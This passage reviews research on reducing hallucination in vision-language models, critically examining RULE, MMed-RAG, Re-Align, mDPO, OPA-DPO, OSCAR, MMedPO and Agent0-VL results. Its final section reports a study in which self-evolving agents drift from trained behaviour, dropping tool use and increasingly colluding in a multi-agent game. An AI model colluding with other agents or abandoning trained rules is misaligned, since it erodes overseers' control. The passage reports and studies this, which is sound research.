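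The comparison is also uneven, because RULE had reports from the same collection as the test images and had trained on questions made from such reports, while the decoding methods had neither advantage. The results show that extra medical data helps a medical model, but they don't show that preference tuning reduces hallucination more than decoding does when both have the same information.

RULE's own ablation is more useful for judging the tuning:

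| Version | IU-Xray | FairVLMed | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75.47 | 63.03 | 75.79 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.15 | 66.21 | 67.35 |
| Retrieval with chosen k | 78.62 | 80.61 | 76.54 |
| Plain retrieval and tuning | 84.07 | 84.81 | 80.14 |
| Chosen k and tuning | 87.84 | 87.12 | 83.92 |

Plain retrieval made the model worse on MIMIC-CXR by more than 8 points. Choosing k reversed that loss, and tuning then added between 6.5 and 9.2 points on each collection. The ablation doesn't include tuning without reports, so some of that gain may come from practice on this kind of question rather than from judging reports better. The format of the training data mattered. On FairVLMed, tuning on yes-or-no questions gave 84.81%, compared with 67.49% for tuning on image descriptions.

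### MMed-RAG: teaching the model to look as well as read

RULE dealt with reports that mislead the model. A model can also give the right answer by copying it from the report without using the image. In *MMed-RAG* (October 2024), Xia, Zhu and colleagues tested for this on FairVLMed. They replaced each eye image with a noisy image from an unrelated case, and LLaVA-Med gave answers that were wrong for the original. They then added reports retrieved for the original image. In 55.08% of these cases, the model gave the original image's answer, although it no longer had that image.

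The test can't quite establish Xia and colleagues' conclusion that the model was taking its answers straight from the reports. The benchmark's questions have only two possible answers and the test began with wrong ones, so any change of answer counts as copying. If the added text had just confused the model into guessing, the copying rate would have been about 50%. But the rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o was only 12.54%, so a retrieved report doesn't necessarily have this effect.

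A second test gave a figure of 43.31%, which the paper first defines as the share of previously correct answers that became wrong after retrieval, and later as the share of errors that retrieval caused. The second definition is more plausible. In the RULE paper, LLaVA-Med's accuracy on this collection rose from 63.0% without retrieval to 66.2% with it. If the model had lost 43% of its correct answers, it would have had to fix more than 80% of its wrong ones to reach 66.2%.

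MMed-RAG first identifies the type of medical image and retrieves reports with a search model trained for that type. It then keeps the reports that come before the first sudden drop in how well they match the image. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the match scores in descending order, the last report kept is the first report i for which log(Sᵢ/Sᵢ₊₁) exceeds a fixed threshold. With scores of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.20, the two values are 0.03 and 0.37, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep two reports.

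Its training data contains three kinds of preference pair:

- **Image pairs** come from cases in which the model, given the report, answers correctly with both the right image and an unrelated noisy one. Training prefers the answer when it accompanies the right image and disprefers it when it accompanies the noisy one.
- **Helpful-report pairs** come from cases in which the model is right with the report and wrong without it. The correct answer is preferred to the wrong one.
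- **Misleading-report pairs** come from the reverse cases, as in RULE. Again the correct answer is preferred.

The image pairs are the closest to the group's view of hallucination. The loss is

L = −log σ( α log[πθ(yw|x) / πo(yw|x)] − α log[πθ(yl|x*) / πo(yl|x*)] )

where x contains the right image, x* contains the noisy one, and πo is the model before tuning. In an image pair, yw and yl are the same answer. The model can reduce the loss only by making that answer depend on the picture.

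An ablation separates the effect of retrieval from that of tuning. The score for questions is the average of accuracy and two related measures, and the score for written reports is the average of three measures of overlap with the doctor's wording.

| Version | IU-Xray, questions | FairVLMed, questions | IU-Xray, reports | FairVLMed, reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.99 | 66.63 | 10.04 | 13.41 |
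| Retrieval by image type | 77.12 | 72.69 | 13.23 | 15.89 |
| With selection of reports | 79.56 | 75.74 | 17.92 | 17.22 |
| With preference tuning | 85.80 | 87.18 | 29.80 | 20.42 |

In question answering, retrieval and selection accounted for about 63% of the total gain on IU-Xray and 44% on FairVLMed, and tuning accounted for the rest. Tuning also cut the copying rate from 55.08% to 28.19% and the 43.31% figure to 8.38%. These drops are better evidence than an accuracy score alone that the model changed how it uses its inputs, though the copying test still has the weakness of two-answer questions.

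Used alone, the image pairs were no more effective than the others, scoring 80.19 on IU-Xray questions against 80.27 for helpful-report pairs and 81.30 for misleading-report pairs. Xia and colleagues write that the best two-way combination was image pairs with misleading-report pairs, but their table shows higher scores for the two kinds of report pair together. Combining all three kinds gave the highest score, 85.58. Each combination also added training data, so part of the gain may come from having more data.

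MMed-RAG improved only slightly on RULE where both were tested. Accuracy rose from 87.84% to 89.54% on IU-Xray and from 87.12% to 87.94% on FairVLMed, but fell from 83.92% to 83.57% on MIMIC-CXR. The MMed-RAG paper lists greedy decoding at 78.32% on MIMIC-CXR and 82.54% on FairVLMed, while the RULE paper has these two figures the other way around. The RULE paper's version fits its precision scores better, so the mistake is probably in the MMed-RAG paper. The swap makes MMed-RAG's lead over greedy decoding on MIMIC-CXR look much larger.

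### Re-Align: retrieval as a source of training pairs

RULE and MMed-RAG use both retrieval and preference tuning, which suggests that the group sees them as complements despite its criticism of other fixes. *RE-ALIGN* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, February 2025) also combines the two, but uses retrieval only to build the training data. Its first and last authors were at Texas A&M University, and Yao was the second-to-last author.

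Re-Align starts with a good answer about an image, written by a stronger model. GPT-4o mini blanks out the words for objects, their attributes and their relationships. The method then finds a similar image in the training set and has a vision-language model fill in the blanks from that image. The result is a plausible description of the wrong image, which becomes the dispreferred response if it differs enough from the original answer. Xing and colleagues consider such errors more natural than those POVID obtained by altering answers or adding noise to images.

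Training adds a second term to the DPO loss, which rewards the model for giving a good answer a higher probability with the right image than with the similar one. MMed-RAG's image pairs work on the same principle but use a noisy, unrelated image, which is an easier test than a similar one. The trained model doesn't use retrieval when it answers.

Xing and colleagues used about 11,000 images and tested the published POVID and CSR models alongside their own. These are the POPE accuracies for LLaVA-1.5 7B, in percent:

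| Training | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.14 | 87.23 | 85.10 |
| POVID | 88.21 | 87.16 | 85.06 |
| CSR | 87.83 | 87.00 | 85.00 |
| Re-Align, ordinary DPO | 88.18 | 87.30 | 85.23 |
| Re-Align, full loss | 88.65 | 87.43 | 85.16 |

Re-Align did best on the random and popular questions, but its largest gain was half a point. On the adversarial questions, which test learned associations most directly, it gained 0.06 points and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on the same data. POVID and CSR made almost no difference, whereas their own papers reported gains of about one point.

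The image term had a clearer effect on a newer model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B. Ordinary DPO raised its accuracy on the random questions from 88.83% to 88.93%, and the full loss raised it to 90.55%. On the adversarial questions, accuracy rose from 86.43% to 86.47% with ordinary DPO and to 87.03% with the full loss. Both versions used the same answer pairs, so the difference between them is fairly direct evidence that training on the image comparison helps. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading prior knowledge, the full method raised overall accuracy from 46.32% to 47.62% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 46.06% to 46.59% for the newer model.

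Tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks, which Xing and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The newer model's score on the reasoning part of MME, a general benchmark, fell from 323.92 to 318.93, but its scores on science questions and on reading text in images rose slightly.

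## How other researchers received the view, and where Yao's work went next (2024 to 2026)

Other researchers accepted the group's explanation of hallucination more readily than its method for reducing it. Several teams also named modality misalignment, a poor match between how a model processes images and text, as a cause. But teams that retested POVID or its training data found much smaller gains than the POVID paper had reported.

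### Uptake of the diagnosis

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into those caused by modality misalignment and those that come from the language model itself. Their example of misalignment is a road sign that bans motor vehicles, which LLaVA describes as a no-parking sign. In their example of the second type, LLaVA reports a car on an empty road because "car" and "road" often appear together in text. Yao's group would count the car as misalignment too, since Zhou and colleagues explained misalignment with the same kind of error, a fork that the model mentions because of a knife. Wu and colleagues therefore use the term more narrowly and treat learned associations as a separate cause.

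Xu, Zhu and colleagues stay closer to the original account in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). They think hallucination occurs mainly because models rely too much on text from pretraining, and they use this idea to choose training images. The model describes each image before and after they add noise. An image's score is the relative rise in perplexity (how unpredictable the description is to the language model) plus the relative fall in how well the description matches the original image. If perplexity rises from 10 to 13 and the match falls from 30 to 24, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. They keep the highest-scoring images.

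This score may not measure reliance on text, because a model that ignored the image completely would write the same description both times and score zero. The next step differs from POVID in that GPT-4V corrects errors the model made instead of inventing errors for it.

### Learning preferences from text alone

In June 2024, four months after POVID, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported in *mDPO* that DPO may barely use the images in its training data. They trained Bunny, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a set of questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from zero to six, the model trained without images did as well or slightly better. A model can apparently learn from such pairs what preferred answers sound like without checking them against an image.

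Their remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which the answer stays the same and only the image changes, as in MMed-RAG's image pairs. The worse image is a crop of the original. mDPO also adds an anchor, which penalises the model if the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was at the start:

L = −log σ( β log[πθ(yw|x) / πref(yw|x)] − δ ), with δ = 0.

Ordinary DPO lacks this safeguard term. With β = 1, the term is 0.41 if the preferred answer's probability has doubled and 1.10 if it has halved.

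The table gives CHAIR-S on Object HalBench (a 300-image version of the CHAIR test) and object coverage on AMBER (a benchmark with more detailed labels). All figures are percentages.

| Training | Bunny, CHAIR-S | Bunny, coverage | LLaVA-1.5 7B, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5 7B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 75.6 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| DPO | 44.3 | 74.1 | 49.0 | 55.1 |
| mDPO | 27.0 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 52.4 |

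Bunny improved but lost coverage. LLaVA improved without losing coverage, so naming fewer objects can't explain its result. The image pairs mattered most. Without them, Bunny's CHAIR-S rose from 27.0% to 40.3%. Using an unrelated image instead of a crop gave 40.7%, so on this measure, image pairs that were easy to tell apart were no better than no pairs at all.

Wang and colleagues did not run POVID or CSR. They quote POVID's scores from another paper and label them "not directly comparable". The objection still applies to CSR's loss, which compares two answers to the same image. CLIP uses the image to choose the better answer, but the model can learn the choice from wording alone. POVID is less exposed because one of its terms uses a noised image. Lee later tested both published models with swapped pictures, and the results fit the objection. MMed-RAG and Re-Align, also from Yao's group,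 do include an image comparison.

### Answers the model would not have written

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, attribute the problem to who wrote the answers. They call an answer on-policy if the model would be reasonably likely to produce it before tuning. The objective behind DPO penalises drift from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence, Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]. Here P(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving answer y, and Q(y) is the starting model's. As Q(y) approaches zero, the penalty for making y likely grows without limit. They conclude that DPO can never teach a strictly off-policy answer.

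"Never" is strictly true only in the limit, as the starting model's probability for an answer approaches zero. If the starting model gives an answer a probability of one in a billion and the tuned model gives it 10%, that answer adds 0.1 × log(10⁸), or about 1.8, to the divergence. With β at 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used, the penalty is 0.18. There is better evidence that such answers are hard to learn in practice. On 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised, ordinary DPO left the model's probabilities almost unchanged.

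Their method, OPA-DPO, has GPT-4V make minimal corrections to the model's own answers. It then fine-tunes the model on those corrections and on reference answers, which makes the model more likely to produce both kinds of answer, before applying preference tuning. The results below are percentages for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The hallucination rate is the share of AMBER answers that contain a hallucination, and RLAIF-V is the rival method from Lee's test.

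| Training | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | CHAIR-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| POVID, published model | 34.3 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| RLAIF-V, published model | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 |
| Fine-tuning step only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| Preference step only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Both steps (OPA-DPO) | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |

The preference step alone cut CHAIR-S by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models learn nothing from off-policy answers. Fine-tuning alone also worked well, with no loss of coverage. Zhou and colleagues got worse results in 2023 when they fine-tuned MiniGPT-4 on LURE's data, so the kind of good answer used for fine-tuning seems to matter a great deal.

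Yang and colleagues argue that because GPT-4V inserted POVID's errors, training LLaVA to reject them does little to reduce the errors LLaVA itself makes. This criticism applies to only half of POVID, which also uses noised images to draw errors from the model. It also fits poorly with POVID's own ablation, in which training on GPT-4V's errors reduced hallucination more than training on the noised images did. Whatever the explanation, the retest counts against POVID, because the published model barely differs from the original on AMBER.

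A separate experiment by Wu and colleagues gave a similar result. Ordinary DPO on POVID's data reduced CHAIR-S only from 52.3% to 48.9%. On RLAIF-V's data it reduced CHAIR-S to 19.1%, though that dataset is nearly five times as large. Their own method, EMPO, reached 38.1% with POVID's data and 7.2% with RLAIF-V's. EMPO adds edited images and questions to the comparisons and generates new bad answers for the POVID examples, so its advantage over DPO on POVID's data doesn't come from the loss alone. On RLAIF-V's data, EMPO's reduction relative to DPO is 63%. Their introduction gives this reduction as 85.9%, but that is roughly the drop from untuned LLaVA.

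CSR already meets the on-policy objection, since the model writes both responses. Yang and colleagues overlook CSR when they write that only RLAIF-V takes this route, but their criticism of RLAIF-V also applies to CSR. If both of the model's responses contain the same hallucination, comparing them can't remove it.

### A teacher that sees more than its student

Good answers from a stronger model may describe details that a weaker model can't see. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that training the weaker model on such answers teaches it to guess. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 7B on 10,000 detailed captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model. LLaVA's hallucination rate on AMBER doubled, from 31.2% to 62.7%, while the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose only from 7.6% to 9.2%. Longer lists of objects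 would produce this pattern, since each extra object is another chance for a caption to contain an error.

This was ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that DPO with a stronger teacher fails. The result also seems to contradict OPA-DPO, where fine-tuning on GPT-4V's corrections helped. The two results are compatible if what matters is how far the training text is from what the student would write. GPT-4V made small changes to LLaVA's answers, while Qwen3-VL wrote new captions at its own level of detail. POVID is an intermediate case, because its preferred answers may mention objects LLaVA can't see, but LLaVA had already trained on those answers. CSR avoids the problem because no teacher writes its answers.

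In a test that bears on the diagnosis, Chen, Yang and colleagues also had LLaVA describe 500 images, then asked it whether each object it had hallucinated was in the image. When they deleted the objects LLaVA now said were absent, CHAIR-I, which had been 14.3%, dropped to 9.3%, and CHAIR-S dropped by 13 points to 36.0%. The drop in CHAIR-I implies that LLaVA rejected about two in five of the hallucinated objects. For those, it could answer correctly when asked directly, as the group's account would suggest. For the rest, the test can't distinguish poor vision from a strong expectation.

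Their method, OSCAR, searches over possible continuations of a caption, scores them, and trains the model on the best and worst with DPO. One score comes from the model's own check of each sentence. The other is zero if a finished caption names any object missing from the COCO labels, and otherwise reflects the model's rating of the caption's quality. After one round, CHAIR-S was 45.6% with only the self-check, 44.0% with only the label-based score, and 32.0% with both. "Self-calibration" therefore depends heavily on human labels, which CHAIR also uses to evaluate the captions.

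After three rounds, CHAIR-S was 27.6%, against 33.6% for POVID. Chen, Yang and colleagues don't say whether they reran POVID. The POPE score they list for it, 86.90, is the same as in the POVID paper, so they probably copied at least that figure. They don't include CSR in the comparison.

### MMedPO: training on lesions

Yao's group returned to preference tuning for medicine in *MMedPO* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025). They repeat the diagnosis that models put textual knowledge ahead of the image. They also argue that existing preference data includes bad answers so absurd that a medical model learns little from rejecting them, such as one that places a gallstone in the lung.

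MMedPO uses two kinds of pair. In one, the correct answer is preferred to a plausible medical error, which comes from the model itself or, failing that, from GPT-4o. In the other, the answer stays the same and the dispreferred version has noise over the diseased area. A medical image tool, MedKLIP, finds that area, and the altered image is

x* = √ξ (x ⊙ h) + √(1 − ξ) (ε ⊙ h) + x ⊙ (1 − h)

where h marks the suspected lesion, ε is random noise, ξ sets how much of the lesion survives, and ⊙ multiplies the images point by point. Everything outside the lesion stays as it was.

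Each pair also gets a weight that multiplies its DPO loss. For written errors, several medical language models, working without the image, take turns scoring the bad answer's clinical relevance until they agree or reach a limit. For lesion pairs, the score is MedKLIP's confidence. The method then subtracts the average score, divides by the spread, and limits the result to a fixed range. The lower limit must be above zero, because a negative weight would train the model towards the bad answer.

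The tests used LLaVA-Med-1.5 and two sets of questions about medical images. The table gives recall for open questions and accuracy for closed ones, in percent. FiSAO is another preference-tuning method, from a paper Yao co-wrote.

| Training | SLAKE, open | SLAKE, closed | VQA-RAD, open | VQA-RAD, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.26 | 61.30 | 29.24 | 63.97 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 42.63 | 61.30 | 33.29 | 64.17 |
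| DPO | 49.30 | 62.02 | 29.76 | 64.70 |
| POVID | 52.43 | 70.35 | 31.77 | 65.07 |
| FiSAO | 52.69 | 70.46 | 32.70 | 64.11 |
| MMedPO | 53.99 | 73.08 | 36.36 | 66.54 |

Zhu and colleagues call plain DPO the best baseline and report that their own method improves on it by an average of 15.8% on open questions and 10.3% on closed ones. But POVID scored higher than DPO on all four measures, and their method's average gains over POVID are only about 9% and 3%. When the model was first given ordinary fine-tuning on the same datasets, POVID's lead over DPO nearly disappeared, with POVID averaging 55.2 across the four measures and DPO 55.0. POVID still did better here than in the outside retests on everyday photographs, though these results come from Yao's own group.

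The ablations partly support training on image comparisons. On IU-Xray reports, training on lesion pairs alone scored 25.00 for overlap with the doctors' wording, compared with 15.66 for training on written errors alone. On VQA-RAD, written errors did slightly better. Targeting the lesion added little. Noise over the whole image scored within a point of lesion noise on all four datasets, including 24.88 on IU-Xray. The weights mattered more on IU-Xray, where they raised the lesion-pair score from 19.30 to 25.00.

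### Agent0-VL: models that misjudge their own reasoning

Yao's recent papers turn to agents, which are models that work through a task in several steps and use outside tools, and to how these agents can improve themselves. *Agent0-VL* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), with Yao as last author, returns to the problem that CSR's CLIP score was meant to solve, which is that a model judges its own answers poorly. The paper calls this "evaluation hallucination": the model rewards a plausible answer that contradicts the image, or marks down a correct but unexpected one. Agent0-VL lets the model use tools when it judges answers, such as running code to check a calculation.

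The same model acts as solver and verifier. As solver, it works through the problem, using tools where needed. As verifier, it gives each step a correctness score from −1 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a written critique. The step's reward is the score times the confidence, plus credit for correct tool use, minus a penalty that keeps the two roles from diverging. When confidence is low, the model redoes the step. Training compares several attempts at each problem and makes the above-average ones more likely, so it no longer needs DPO's fixed preference pairs.

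This work also uses newer base models than most tests of POVID and its rivals, which used LLaVA-1.5, from 2023. Across seven benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, charts and science, Agent0-VL raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 58.3 to 65.6 and of Qwen3-VL-8B from 70.3 to 74.6. On HallusionBench, the benchmark closest to the group's earlier work on hallucination, the two models' scores rose from 65.0 to 72.9 and from 72.1 to 74.3. The smaller gains on the stronger model suggest that the method has less to fix in newer models.

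Without tools, the 7B version scored 67.5 on HallusionBench, so tools account for about two thirds of the gain. OSCAR's weak result with only a self-check also supports the argument that a model's unaided judgement is a poor training signal. But code is better suited to checking a geometric calculation than to checking whether a fork is on a table, and these benchmarks don't measure invented objects in captions. Liu and colleagues describe the training as free of external rewards, though it starts with 200,000 examples whose solutions GPT-5 and a larger Qwen model helped write. That first stage alone raised the HallusionBench score by only 0.8 points.

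### Whether trained behaviour lasts

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), published a month before Agent0-VL and again with Yao as last author, examined how self-improvement can undo earlier training. The experiments used text-only agents, and "alignment" here means trained behaviour such as following a rule, rather than the matching of images and text. "Self-evolution" means that the agent sees a record of its past choices and rewards in its prompt, while its weights stay the same.

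In one test, the researchers used DPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then gave it easy problems before hard ones. The penalty was 0.7 units for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, so skipping the tool was the better choice on easy problems. After five rounds, tool use on hard problems had fallen from 59.2% to 28.7%, and accuracy from 62.4% to 49.0%. The untuned model fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%.

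Han and colleagues conclude that preference tuning can make the collapse worse. The tuned model did lose more, but it started higher. If the test had 157 problems, which fits the percentages, the two models finished two problems apart. It is also doubtful that the agent was serving its own interests. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, so the tool was worth its extra 0.5 units if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The agent seems to have applied a habit from easy problems to hard ones.

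The other tests had mixed results. In a game where eight agents could gain by colluding, DPO lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% when collusion needed four agents to succeed. The rate then climbed as agents saw collusion succeed. When it needed six or eight agents, early failures reduced collusion instead. In a bargaining game, agents trained with DPO kept to their assigned roles over six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly strayed from theirs.

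None of this measures hallucination, but the mathematics test concerns tool use, which Agent0-VL relies on in place of unaided reasoning. Agent0-VL rewards tool use directly and changes the model's weights, and its accuracy rose in each of three training rounds. The decline in tool use that Han and colleagues found came after training, when a run of easy successes filled the prompt.
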